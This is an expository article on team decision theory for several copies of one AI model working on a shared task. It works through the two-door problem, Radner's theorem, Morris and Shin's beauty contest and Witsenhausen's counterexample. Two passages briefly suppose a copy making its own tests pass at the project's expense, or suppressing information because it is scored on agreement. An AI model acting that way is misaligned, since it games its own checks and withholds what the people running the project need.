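# When copies of an AI agent should ignore what they know to stay coordinated

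## Copies, local information and the two-door problem

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A company can load that file onto many machines, and developers now often run several copies of a model on one job. For example, one copy might read the error logs while another rewrites the module that caused the errors. The copies work towards the same outcome and reason in much the same way, but each has seen things the others have not.

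In the 1950s, economists began to study how a group in that position should act, under the name of team theory. Control engineers later took up the question for systems with several controllers, and AI researchers for teams of robots. One counterintuitive consequence of the theory is that a team member sometimes does better to ignore what it has seen, because the others can then predict what it will do.

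### What copies share

The programmer Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic as saying that every server running a given Claude model loads the same file, which never changes. That file contains the model's weights, so copies share everything the model learned in training, including habits of weighing evidence. Copies often share more than this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a user can run several sessions as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each new member loads the project's instruction file, the connections to outside tools, and "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. By default, it also runs on the same model as the lead session.

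The leader's conversation does not carry over to the members. Each member works in its own context window, the text that the model takes as input, made up of its instructions, the files it has opened, the results its tools returned and its own earlier output. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, says that instances in general have contexts that do not overlap and share no memory, and that many last only long enough for one subtask, without knowing where it fits in the whole.

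*Context Language Models* (2026) has a compact formula for the ordinary case. Let c_t be the context at step t and f_θ the model with weights θ. Then

c_{t+1} = c_t ⊕ f_θ(c_t),

where ⊕ means joining the new text onto the old. All copies have the same θ, so they can differ only in c and in the luck of the draw. (A model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random.) The luck does not stay luck for long. Whatever the software picks joins the context, so two copies that start from identical prompts soon hold different texts and reason onward from those.

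Copies, then, reason alike but have different evidence, though this is only an approximation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested nine models, each of which wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in five contexts, including news, a vlog and Reddit. Changing the context changed both the register a model wrote in and the point at which it gave a verdict. These contexts differ far more than those of two copies working on one code base, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Still, a copy cannot simply assume that another copy with different text in front of it would draw the same conclusion from the same fact.

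### Teams, and who knows what

Team theory goes back to Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Marschak and Roy Radner later defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) explains that people in an organisation usually control different actions, have different information and pursue different goals, and that team theory drops only the difference in goals. A team is thus a group of decision makers with one shared payoff and different information. Copies of one model fit that description well, though nothing guarantees it. A copy whose instructions mention only its own tests may get them to pass at the expense of the project, a conflict that team theory excludes by assumption.

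A copy's local information, also called private information, is what it has observed and the others have not. Common information is what every copy has and can base its action on, such as the shared prompt, shared files and messages that reached all of them. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) make this distinction exact in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, where each controller has a current observation, a local memory and access to a shared memory. The shared memory only grows, and whatever a controller sends there is removed from its local memory, so no item is in both.

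Common knowledge is a stronger condition: everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the formal model, facts in the shared memory are also common knowledge, because a protocol fixed in advance determines what enters that memory. Real copies can all know a fact without its being common knowledge. In a Claude Code team, a member has to message each recipient separately. If the leader tells three members that a password has changed, all three know it, but none can tell from its own message whether the other two do. By contrast, every member loads the project's instruction file at the start and can work out that the others did too.

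Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, use the term information structure for who knows what, and when. Each member knows at least its own past observations and actions, and at most everyone's. Between these extremes, members may see one another's records after a delay of k steps, or pool all their records every k steps, like programmers who merge their changes once a day.

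A policy is a rule that tells a member what to do for each thing it might observe, and a joint policy is a set of such rules, one for each member. A coordination error is a combination of actions that at least one member would have changed had it known what the others were doing. For example, Anthropic warns that two members that edit the same file overwrite each other's work. Each edit may be sound, but either member would have waited or worked elsewhere had it known about the other.

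In a team, as Ui notes, more information is always more favourable, whereas it can leave people worse off when their goals conflict. This holds for a team that follows the best joint policy for the information it has, because under such a policy members can disregard whatever does not help. The result therefore does not undermine the case for ignoring information when one copy would react alone to something new while the others carried on as before.

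### The two-door problem

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted a familiar puzzle about a tiger to a team of two, and this version became a standard test problem. A simplified version is enough to show the difficulty.

Two copies face two doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. Each copy gets one hint about where the tiger is. Each hint is right 85 per cent of the time, the figure Nair and colleagues used, whether or not the other hint is right. Neither copy learns the other's hint. Each then opens the left door, opens the right door or waits, and the team receives a single payoff.

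| What the copies do | Payoff to the team |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| Both wait | −2 |
| Any other combination | −100 |

In the published problem, a copy that acts alone can still do well. If it opens the treasure door while the other agent listens, the team gets 9, although opening the tiger's door alone gives −101. The agents can also listen again before opening a door. The simplified version gives a flat −100 for any failure to match, which makes a mismatch the worst possible outcome, worse than meeting the tiger together. This makes it a hard case by design, and its results may not hold where the penalty for a mismatch is small.

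The payoffs also distinguish two kinds of failure. If the copies open different doors, they have made a coordination error, because either would have switched had it known the other's choice. If both open the tiger's door, they have coordinated but misjudged where the tiger is. Knowing the other's choice would not have given either copy a reason to switch, since switching alone would have lowered the team's payoff from −50 to −100.

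A lone agent gains 20 from the treasure, loses 50 to the tiger and loses 2 by waiting. If its only hint is hearing the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door yields 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 on average. Waiting yields −2, so the agent opens the door.

Each copy in the team has the same evidence about the tiger as an agent acting alone, but it does not know what the other copy heard. Both hints are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, so they agree 74.5 per cent of the time and conflict the other 25.5 per cent. In the model of Nair and colleagues, agents know each other's policies when they act but not each other's observations. Copies are in much the same position, because each can expect the other to do as it does on the same hint, but about a quarter of the time the other has a different one. If the two could share their hints,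 agreement would locate the tiger with 97 per cent confidence, while conflict would put them back at even odds. Should a copy that hears the tiger on the left open the right door, or act as though it had heard nothing?

### The general model

The two-door problem is a small decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model for a team whose members act over time on different observations. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) defines a Dec-POMDP as a tuple of nine parts, which can be written ⟨D, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, h, b₀⟩.

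| Part | Meaning | In the two-door problem |
|---|---|---|
| D | The set of agents | The two copies |
| S | The possible states of the world | Tiger left, tiger right |
| A | The joint actions, one action per agent | Nine pairs drawn from open left, open right, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | Plays no part, since the problem ends after one decision |
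| Ω | The joint observations, one observation per agent | Four pairs of hints |
| O | The probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the resulting state | Each hint right with probability 0.85, independently |
| R | The reward for each joint action in each state | The payoffs above |
| h | The horizon, or number of steps | One decision, after the hints |
| b₀ | The probability of each state at the start | One half each |

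At each step, every agent chooses an action based only on what it has observed so far. The combined actions yield a reward and may change the state, and each agent then receives only its own part of the next observation. The agents don't have to see the reward. The model has no separate communication channel, so communication has to happen through actions and observations, as when one agent marks a blackboard and another sees the mark. Shared files and messages between copies fit in the same way. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

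The two-door problem is small enough to solve by checking every joint policy. A rule names one of three actions for each of two hints, so there are 3² = 9 rules per copy and 81 joint policies. If the hints and decisions went on for three rounds, each copy would have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible histories of hints, and the number of joint policies would pass 20 trillion. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete even for two agents, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

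This hardness comes partly from dividing information among the agents. Oliehoek and Amato point out that the worst case is just as hard even when the agents' combined observations would reveal the state completely. But if agents can share everything they see without penalty, they can keep one collective belief, and the textbook chapter *Collaborative Agents* notes that any single-agent method then applies. Copies on a real task mostly fall between those cases, and expecting them to work out the best joint policy on the spot would be optimistic.

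### What "ignoring" can mean

To ignore an observation can mean several things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for another.

In the simplest case, disregard, the copy does the same thing whatever it observes. Three of the nine rules in the two-door problem work this way (always open left, always open right, always wait). Oliehoek and Amato call a predetermined sequence of actions an open-loop plan. A copy that disregards its hint chooses to act like an agent that observes nothing useful, which can only follow an open-loop plan.

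Discounting is a milder approach, in which the copy still responds to what it observes, but less than a lone agent would on the same evidence. The lone agent at the two doors should open one as soon as it is about 69 per cent sure the treasure is behind it, because 20p − 50(1 − p) exceeds −2 once p is above 48/70. A copy that discounted its hints might wait until it was 90 per cent sure, so it would not act on an 85 per cent hint. Where choices come in degrees, as when several copies adjust a shared estimate, a copy that discounts its evidence makes a smaller adjustment.

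A copy can also make full use of its observation, but only in the way that a rule agreed beforehand allows. Suppose the copies on a software project have agreed that whoever finds a failing test adds it to a shared list and leaves the repair to the copy that owns the file. The finder's observation changes what the team does, but the finder does not act on its own view of how to respond, even if it could fix the fault in a minute. Nayyar and colleagues call a function that turns a member's local information into an action a prescription, and the function is chosen using only common information.

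Ignoring local information can overlap with using it according to a rule, since the rule may require a copy to disregard or discount what it saw. The difference is that a copy following a rule gives up its discretion instead of discarding the information. The other copies therefore know in advance how it will respond to each thing it might see, though not which of those things it will see.

A copy can ignore what it hears when choosing an action without believing anything false. If it hears the tiger on the left and waits, it can still correctly believe that the tiger is on the left with probability 85 per cent.

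## How much weight a local observation deserves in a team

At the two doors, a copy that hears the tiger on the left should wait. If each copy opens the door its own hint favours, the team averages about −12.2 (0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100), because the hints conflict about a quarter of the time. If both wait whatever they hear, the team gets −2, and none of the other 79 joint policies does better.

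Whether the agents should follow their hints depends on the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty for opening different doors were 50 instead of 100, following the hints would average about +0.6, which is better than waiting. This holds for penalties below about 60. Team theory helps to find such thresholds, and when actions can vary by degree, it can give the exact weight a hint should get.

### Choosing rules together

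Marschak offered the team, a particularly simple form of organisation, as a first step in a task too big to do at once. The simplest teams are static. In *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, Malikopoulos (2021) calls a team static when no member's decision affects what another member observes, and dynamic when at least one member's decision does. The two-door problem is static because both hints arrive before anyone acts.

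If the members of a static team choose their rules together before they observe anything, extra local information cannot hurt them, as Ui noted. In the doors example, copies with hints can choose from 81 joint policies, including the nine available to copies without hints, so the best of the 81 cannot be worse than the best of the nine. Here the two are equally good, so the hints do not help this team.

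If each copy acts on its hint as a lone agent would, the team scores −12.2, about ten points less than if neither copy had received a hint.

A joint policy is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it by changing only its own rule. Malikopoulos describes a search for such policies that fixes every member's rule except one, finds the best rule for that member, moves on to the next, and stops when no member can improve the policy. The best joint policy is always person-by-person optimal, but worse ones can be too, so the search may not find the best one. In the two-door problem, nine joint policies are person-by-person optimal, namely every one in which both copies use the same rule, and their payoffs range from −2 down to about −61. In the worst of them, each copy opens the door where it heard the tiger. A copy that expects its partner to do this still does best by doing the same,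 because any other response raises the chance of a mismatch from about 25 per cent to about 75 per cent or more.

Copies of one model are prone to settling on a bad rule together. Each copy can reason that the others probably follow the same rule, and if they do, its own rule looks right. Checking whether one copy would do better by deviating won't reveal the problem. Someone has to compare how well the whole team would do under each rule.

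### Radner's theorem

The trap disappears in an important class of static team problems, those with quadratic loss (errors count by their squares and products) and Gaussian, or bell-shaped, uncertainties. This result, which now carries Radner's name, is the best known from *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), work that circulated before it reached a journal in 1962.

Gattami (2012), in *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization*, states it as follows. The state of the world is a Gaussian vector x. Member i observes y_i = C_i x + v_i, where the matrix C_i picks out what it can see and v_i is Gaussian noise, and it chooses an action u_i that depends on y_i alone. If everyone knew x, the ideal actions would be u = Lx for some matrix L. The team minimises

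E[(u − Lx)ᵀ Q (u − Lx)],

where Q is a positive definite matrix that sets the cost of each combination of errors. The best joint policy is then unique and linear: each member multiplies its observation by a fixed number, or a fixed matrix if it observes several things.

The proof treats joint policies as points in a space where a policy's squared distance from the ideal Lx is its expected loss. The best linear policy is the linear point nearest to Lx, so the line joining the two is perpendicular to the set of linear policies. This means that each member's share of the remaining error, weighted by Q, is uncorrelated with every linear function of what that member saw. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, uncorrelated means independent, so no function of the member's observation can predict that weighted error. Moving to a nonlinear policy therefore only adds to the loss, by the squared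 distance between that policy and the best linear one.

The perpendicularity condition applies to each member separately, so it is equivalent to person-by-person optimality. In this setting, checking person-by-person optimality is therefore enough to show that the team's decision rules are optimal.

The best policy can be harder to find outside the conditions of Radner's result. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts that result with a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general static team problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that solves every case is unlikely to exist. Malikopoulos notes that if the payoff function is concave but made of flat pieces, person-by-person optimality may not identify the best policy. The problem still reduces to linear programming, as *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* demonstrates. Hard limits can also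 make the best rule nonlinear. In Gattami's example, an action u should be as small as possible while staying within a fixed distance of x. The best rule keeps u at zero until x is more than that distance from zero, then moves u just far enough to stay within it.

The shortcut called certainty equivalence fails even where Radner's theorem holds. The method is to work out what each member would do if it knew everything, then have each member substitute its own best estimate for what it doesn't know. Researchers believed for a while that this worked for teams, according to *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (Gattami, 2017).

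Gattami's 2012 paper has a counterexample in which two members try to make their actions add up to an unknown x while keeping each action small. The loss is (x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂². Each member observes y, which is x plus its own noise, and x and both noises have variance 1. Fully informed members would each choose x/3. Each member's best estimate of x is y/2, so the shortcut of substituting that estimate for x gives u = y/6, with an expected loss of 0.611. The best team rule is u = y/5, with an expected loss of 0.600. The shortcut does worse because each member counts on the other to supply a third of the estimated x. The other also discounts its noisy observation, so on average it supplies only half that amount, and both members should therefore respond more strongly to what they observe.

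### The weight on a hint

In that example the team should respond more strongly than the shortcut suggests, but when the members' actions need to match, it should respond less strongly. The size of this second correction is easy to derive. The model below is an original illustration built from standard parts, not a published result.

Suppose many copies are drafting one long economic forecast, a chapter each, and every chapter needs a figure for growth. The shared prompt supplies a default. The true figure differs from the default by an unknown amount θ, with mean 0 and variance s. Each copy has read different documents and gets a hint x = θ + noise, where the noise has variance t and is independent from copy to copy. All these quantities are Gaussian. Each copy then moves its chapter's figure away from the default by an amount a. The forecast suffers if the figures are wrong, and it also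 suffers if the chapters disagree. Writing ā for the average of all the copies' choices, the loss is

(1 − r) × E(a − θ)² + r × E(a − ā)²,

where r, between 0 and 1, sets how much agreement matters relative to accuracy.

For any finite number of copies Radner's theorem applies, so the best joint policy is linear and unique. The copies are interchangeable, so a unique best policy must treat them alike, and every copy uses a = kx with the same k. (Gattami (2015), in *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints*, extends the theorem to infinitely many members, but only if the noise variances add up to a finite total. An endless supply of equally noisy copies violates that, so "many" here means a large finite number.)

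With many copies the noise averages out, and ā is very nearly kθ. A copy's distance from the average is then k times its own noise, and its distance from the truth is that same amount minus (1 − k)θ. Putting these into the loss gives

L(k) = (1 − r)(1 − k)² s + k² t.

The first term is the error that all the chapters share because they moved too little. The second is scatter. It counts in full, whatever r is, because a copy's own noise makes its chapter both wrong and out of line. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(1 − r)(1 − k)s + 2kt = 0, and so

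k* = (1 − r)s / ((1 − r)s + t).

At r = 0 this is s/(s + t), the weight a lone agent should give its hint. As r rises, the weight falls exactly as it would if the default had become more reliable. The copies rely more on the default because the others have it too, not because they have any new reason to believe it.

Take s = t = 1 and r = 0.8.

| Rule | Weight k | Shared error | Scatter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
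| Lone agent's weight | 1/2 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Ignore the hint | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Team weight | 1/6 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.167 |

Giving the hint the weight a lone agent would give it produces the most accurate chapters but the worst forecast. Ignoring the hint produces a better forecast, and giving it a small weight produces the best of the three.

Ignoring beats the lone agent's weight whenever (1 − r)s is less than L(s/(s + t)), which simplifies to

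r > (s + t)/(s + 2t).

When s = t, the threshold is 2/3. It falls towards 1/2 as the hints get noisier and rises towards 1 as they get more precise. So if accuracy matters at least as much as agreement, ignoring the hints never improves even on the naive rule.

The same formula shows what happens as the hints improve. Keep s = 1 and r = 0.8.

| Noise variance t | Loss at the lone agent's weight | Loss at the team weight |
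|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| 1/4 | 0.168 | 0.111 |

A team that chooses jointly how much weight to give its hints gains from every improvement in them. When the copies each reason alone, however, a moderately accurate hint leaves the team worse off than no hint, and hints help only once their noise variance drops below 1/3. Improving the documents would therefore make that team's forecast worse at first, and better only later.

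In this model, ignoring a local observation completely is never the best rule while r is below 1. Raising k slightly from 0 cuts the shared error roughly in proportion to k, while the scatter grows only with k², so a small enough response does more good than harm. At the two doors a small response is impossible, because a copy cannot open a door slightly. Whether a small response is possible probably matters more in practice than the exact formula. A copy adjusting a number, an estimate or a degree of caution can usually just discount what it saw, but one choosing between incompatible designs may have to ignore it.

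The weight also depends on team size. With n copies, t in the formula for k* becomes t(1 − r/n), because each copy's own noise pulls the average towards it. In the example, the best weight is 1/2 for one copy, 1/4 for two and about 0.18 for ten, and it approaches 1/6 as the team grows. Most of the drop comes from adding the second copy.

A copy that doubts whether the others will follow the team rule can work out its best response to whatever they do. If the others use weight k, its own best weight is (1 − r + rk) × s/(s + t). Here that is 0.3 if the others use the lone agent's weight of 1/2, and 0.1 if they ignore their hints entirely. If all the copies start at 1/2 and repeatedly switch to their best response, their weights go to 0.3, 0.22, then about 0.19, approaching the team optimum of 1/6. This person-by-person search takes several rounds, so copies that stop after one step of reasoning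 about each other will still respond too strongly to their hints.

The example assumes independent noise, which fits copies of a single model badly because they may misread similar documents in similar ways. Suppose the error in each hint has a part with variance c that all copies share and an independent part with variance t. The best weight becomes (1 − r)s / ((1 − r)(s + c) + t). If the total error variance stays at 1 but half of it is shared, the weight in the example rises from 1/6 to 1/4. If all of it is shared, the weight rises to 1/2, the same as for a lone agent. Shared errors leave the chapters wrong but consistent, so there is less to gain by discounting the hints.

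Some teams should give a local observation more weight than a lone agent would. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, recall an example of Radner's in which two members are penalized for their squared errors and for the product of those errors: (a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)² + 2q(a₁ − θ)(a₂ − θ), with q positive. The product term increases the penalty when both err in the same direction. Relying on the shared default would make them do that, so each should trust its own hint more. With the same hints as before, the best weight is (1 + q)s / ((1 + q)s + t), which is 0.6 when q = 0.5 and s = t.

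### When agents have separate payoffs

All of this assumes that the agents share one loss. Morris and Shin studied a large population in which each agent has its own payoff, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about much the same behaviour.

Their agents see a public signal, which everyone shares, and a private one. Each wants its action to be close to the true state θ, with weight 1 − r, and close to other people's actions, with weight r. The second part is a contest, on the model of Keynes's beauty contest, in which players try to guess what others will pick. An agent scores by being nearer to the crowd than agents are on average, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In equilibrium each agent gives its private signal the weight

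β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)),

where α and β are the precisions (one over the variance) of the public and private signals. If the default in the forecast example stands in for the public signal, so that α = 1/s and β = 1/t, this is exactly k*.

The weight k* is the best possible rule for the forecast, but not for Morris and Shin's population. The contest payoffs sum to zero across the population, so total welfare depends only on accuracy and would be highest if each agent used the plain weight β/(α + β). With equal precisions and r = 0.8, agents put a weight of 1/6 on their private signals when 1/2 would be best, and their mean squared error is 0.72 instead of 0.50.

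Morris and Shin trace the low weight on a local observation to agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose the public and private signals are equally precise and the public signal is 0. An agent whose private signal is 1 estimates the state at 1/2. It expects the others' private signals to average about 1/2 and expects them to halve what they see, so it puts their average estimate at 1/4. Its guess about what they think others estimate is lower still. Each further step is closer to the public signal, and these steps matter more the more an agent cares about matching the others. The same reasoning applies to copies with a shared loss, except that for them it leads to the right weight.

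Because agents overreact to public information, a better public signal can make the population worse off. With r = 0.8 and a private precision of 20, raising the public precision from 1 to 2 raises the mean squared error from 0.072 to 0.078. This cannot happen to a team that chooses its rules jointly. Even without joint choice, more public precision does harm only if the ratio of private to public precision, β/α, exceeds 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)). That bound is never lower than 8, so the private signal must be more than eight times as precise as the public one. Svensson's (2005) reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, is subtitled "Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con".

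Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, give a general way to tell the two situations apart. Their benchmark is the rule that would give agents the highest expected payoff if they could agree on it in advance but could not pool what they know. An earlier version, *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (2005), calls this the "team problem" and takes the idea from Radner. Angeletos and Pavan compare the equilibrium degree of coordination with the socially optimal degree. The equilibrium degree is how far an agent's best action moves when the average action moves by one unit. The socially optimal degree is how far it would have to move for self-interested agents to follow the benchmark rule.

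In Morris and Shin's contest, the equilibrium degree of coordination is r and the optimal degree is zero, so agents coordinate too much. In an investment example where the return on each agent's investment rises with the others' investment, agents coordinate too little, because none of them counts the benefit its investment brings to the others. The optimal degree in that example is twice the equilibrium one. If the equilibrium degree is 0.3 and the public and private information are equally precise, agents give 41 per cent of the total weight to private information, when 29 per cent would be best.

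In the forecast both degrees equal r, so all the copies would arrive at the team weight even if each minimised only its own chapter's loss. The difference between the degrees matters when a copy's instructions do not match what the project needs. If a project needs only accuracy but a copy is scored on agreement with the others, that copy would be in the position of Morris and Shin's agents and would suppress information the project could have used.

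### When an action is also a message

The cases so far assume that no member sees what another did before acting. Copies that work on shared files constantly do, since each one reads the edits made before it. Such a team is dynamic, and a copy that discounts its evidence also passes less of it on to the others, which is how herding begins.

In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) showed how much even one such link changes. Two controllers act in turn. The first sees a number exactly and may shift it. The second sees the shifted number blurred by noise of variance 1 and guesses what it is. The team's loss is the squared error of the guess plus a term proportional to the square of the shift. The starting number and the noise are Gaussian, the loss is quadratic, and the shift and noise are simply added to the number. Many people had conjectured that linear rules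 must be best in any problem of this kind.

In the most studied case, the original number has a standard deviation of 5, and shifting it adds 0.04 times the square of the shift to the team's loss. With a linear rule, the first controller has two sensible options. It can leave the number almost alone, so that the loss comes mainly from the blur in what the second controller sees, or it can shrink the number almost to zero, which adds about 0.04 × 25 to the loss. Either way, the team's total loss is about 0.96.

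Witsenhausen's rule has the first controller move every positive number to +5 and every negative one to −5. The second controller then sees a value close to +5 or −5 and almost never confuses the two. The loss drops to about 0.40. As the penalty for shifting a number shrinks and the spread of the numbers grows in step, the loss tends to 0.404 under this rule and to 1 under the best linear rule.

Rules with more steps do better. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) computes a rule with seven steps, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, that loses only 0.171. Earlier numerical work also settled on seven steps and found that slightly sloped steps do a little better than flat ones.

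Gattami's 2017 paper attributes the failure of linear rules to a signalling incentive. The first controller's shift changes the number and also gives the second controller information about it. A slightly altered version of the problem is exactly the problem of sending a number over a noisy channel. Linear rules are optimal again when the incentive is removed. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, found that they are optimal in a family of such two-stage problems whenever the loss contains no product of the two decisions. Gattami also cites a proof that they are optimal if the team minimizes its worst-case loss instead of its average loss.

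Witsenhausen proved that a best rule exists but could not find it, and in 2017 Gattami still described it as unknown. In October 2026, researchers were still studying where linear rules stop being optimal, which is the subject of *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026).

In the step rules, the first controller knows the number exactly but acts only on which step it belongs to, because the second controller could not have read the finer detail through the noise. No single weight describes this use of its observation. Copies that hand work to one another face a similar choice. A copy that has found a subtle fault in a module might leave a detailed account that the next copy could misread, or mark the module with one of a few agreed labels, such as "safe to build on" or "do not touch". The label leaves out most of what the copy knows, but the next copy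 is much less likely to misread it.

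## Shared information and the imaginary coordinator

A label such as "do not touch" works only if the next copy reads it the way the first copy meant it. The first copy therefore has to predict how the next will interpret the label, and the next has to infer what the first meant. Mahajan (2026), in *Efficiently searching for good agent state based policies in Dec-POMDPs*, shows that this kind of reasoning leads to an infinite regress when two agents act over time. The first agent needs a belief about the world and about what the second has observed. Because the second acts on its own belief, the first also needs a belief about that belief, then a belief about the second's belief about the first's belief, and so on.

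The common-information approach of Nayyar and colleagues stops the regress by imagining a coordinator who knows only what every member of the team knows. The coordinator gives each member a prescription, a rule for turning local information into an action, because it cannot see the local information it would need to pick the best action itself. Members then know one another's rules, even though they cannot always predict one another's actions.

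### Why the coordinator chooses rules

Mahajan and Mannan argue that any single calculation that finds the best joint policy must take roughly this form. Every member must be able to carry out the calculation, so its inputs can only be common information. If it produced one fixed action per member, nobody would act on local information, and the team would generally do worse. It must therefore produce a function for each member that maps what that member has seen to an action.

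Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the gain with a small problem. Two controllers share one observation, each also has a private one, and every observation and action has two possible values. Each controller faces four combinations of shared and private observation, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, which makes 256 possible pairs of rules. The coordinator considers each value of the shared observation separately. For each value, a controller has only four ways to map its private observation to an action, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs of prescriptions, or 32 across both values.

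This takes less work because what the team should do when the shared observation is 0 doesn't affect what it should do when the observation is 1. Likewise, two copies that have read the same prompt can decide how to use their local information given that prompt, without considering the other prompts they might have received.

### The method step by step

The full method handles a team that acts over T steps. At step t each copy has the common record C_t (the shared memory) and its local information L_t^i (its latest observation and its own memory). The coordinator sees C_t alone and chooses a prescription γ_t^i for each copy, which then acts by filling in the blank:

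u_t^i = γ_t^i(L_t^i).

The coordinator's problem has only one decision maker and is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the single-agent model that the Dec-POMDP generalizes to several agents. The hidden state is the state of the world together with the local information of every copy. The local information is included because the coordinator doesn't know it and the copies' next actions depend on it. The coordinator's action is the set of prescriptions, and its observation Z_t is whatever the copies add to the common record after acting. The problem is a POMDP because, given the hidden state and the prescriptions, nothing earlier affects what happens next.

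A decision maker in a POMDP can base everything on its belief, the probability it gives to each hidden state. Here the belief is

π_t(x, ℓ) = P(X_t = x, L_t = ℓ | C_t, γ_1, …, γ_{t−1}),

where x is a state of the world and ℓ lists what each copy has seen. When the copies add something to the record, the coordinator updates its belief by a fixed function, π_{t+1} = η(π_t, γ_t, Z_t). It strikes out every combination of x and ℓ that would have led the copies, following their prescriptions, to add something else. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Then it works out where the world may have moved and what the copies may have observed next.

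In the two-door example, the coordinator starts with eight possible combinations, because the tiger can be in two places and the copies can hear four different pairs of hints. If each hint is right 85 per cent of the time, the probability that the tiger is on the left and both copies heard it there is about 36 per cent. If both copies then write "left" in a shared file, only two combinations remain possible, and rescaling their probabilities gives a 97 per cent chance that the tiger is on the left.

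Dynamic programming then finds the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last step. Nayyar and colleagues minimise a cost, but in terms of payoffs the rule is

V_t(π) = max over γ of E[R_t + V_{t+1}(η(π, γ, Z_t))],

with V_{T+1} = 0. In words, the coordinator picks the prescriptions with the best sum of immediate payoff and future value, and future value depends on what everyone will know afterwards. This is how the method takes care of signalling. A prescription that earns little now may still be the best choice if the resulting actions reveal something useful.

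Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator can do exactly as well as the real team. Any joint policy can be turned into a strategy for the coordinator, which reads the common record, fills it into each copy's rule, and hands each copy the rule that remains, which depends only on that copy's private information. In the other direction, any coordinator strategy gives the copies a joint policy, because each copy can look up its prescription and apply it. If both versions of the team face the same random events, they make the same observations, take the same actions and reach the same states at every step, so their payoffs are equal. Mahajan and Mannan point out that no one has to play the coordinator, since each copy can do the calculation alone from what all the copies know.

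### What silence can mean

Mahajan and Mannan work through an example in which two devices share a communication channel. Each device can store one packet of data and sees only its own store, but both see what either device sent a moment ago. A transmission fails if both devices send at once or if outside traffic is occupying the channel. Each successful transmission adds 1 to the reward, and each attempt subtracts c.

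The only local fact that matters is whether a device has a packet, so a prescription is one of two instructions, "send if you have a packet" or "hold". If a device told to send stays silent, everyone learns that its store was empty and the common belief changes, but nobody learns anything from the silence of a device told to hold. If the first device starts with an empty store and has a 30 per cent chance of receiving a new packet at each step, the probability that it has a packet is 30 per cent after one step and 51 per cent after two steps on hold.

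When c is 0.3, the best strategy has both devices hold if they found the channel busy on the previous step. Otherwise, the device more likely to have a packet may send and the other must hold. A device with a packet therefore often stays silent because the common record makes it the other device's turn. Each device uses what it knows about its own store only on its turn. If the two are equally likely to have a packet, either may have the turn, but they must agree on which.

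Copies on a software project could use the same device. If they have agreed that any copy that finds a failing test will post it within the hour, then after an hour without posts, every copy can conclude that the others' tests passed. Without the agreement, they could conclude very little from the silence.

### The number of prescriptions

For all its elegance the method does not make hard problems easy. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, give the number of joint prescriptions at one step as the product, over the agents, of

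(number of actions)^(number of possible values of local information).

In the paper's example, two defenders of a computer network each choose whether to block a set of attacks. Each defender has four possible local memories, so there are 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256 joint prescriptions. For the two-door problem, the formula gives the 81 pairs already counted.

The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of histories a copy could have seen. If each copy at the doors collected three hints and shared none of them, it would have eight possible histories and 3⁸ = 6,561 prescriptions, and the pair would have about 43 million. After ten private hints, the number of prescriptions for a single copy has 489 digits. If the copies instead pool their old hints after every step, only the latest hint is private, and the number for the pair stays at 81. Regular sharing therefore gives the team better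 information and far fewer rules to choose from.

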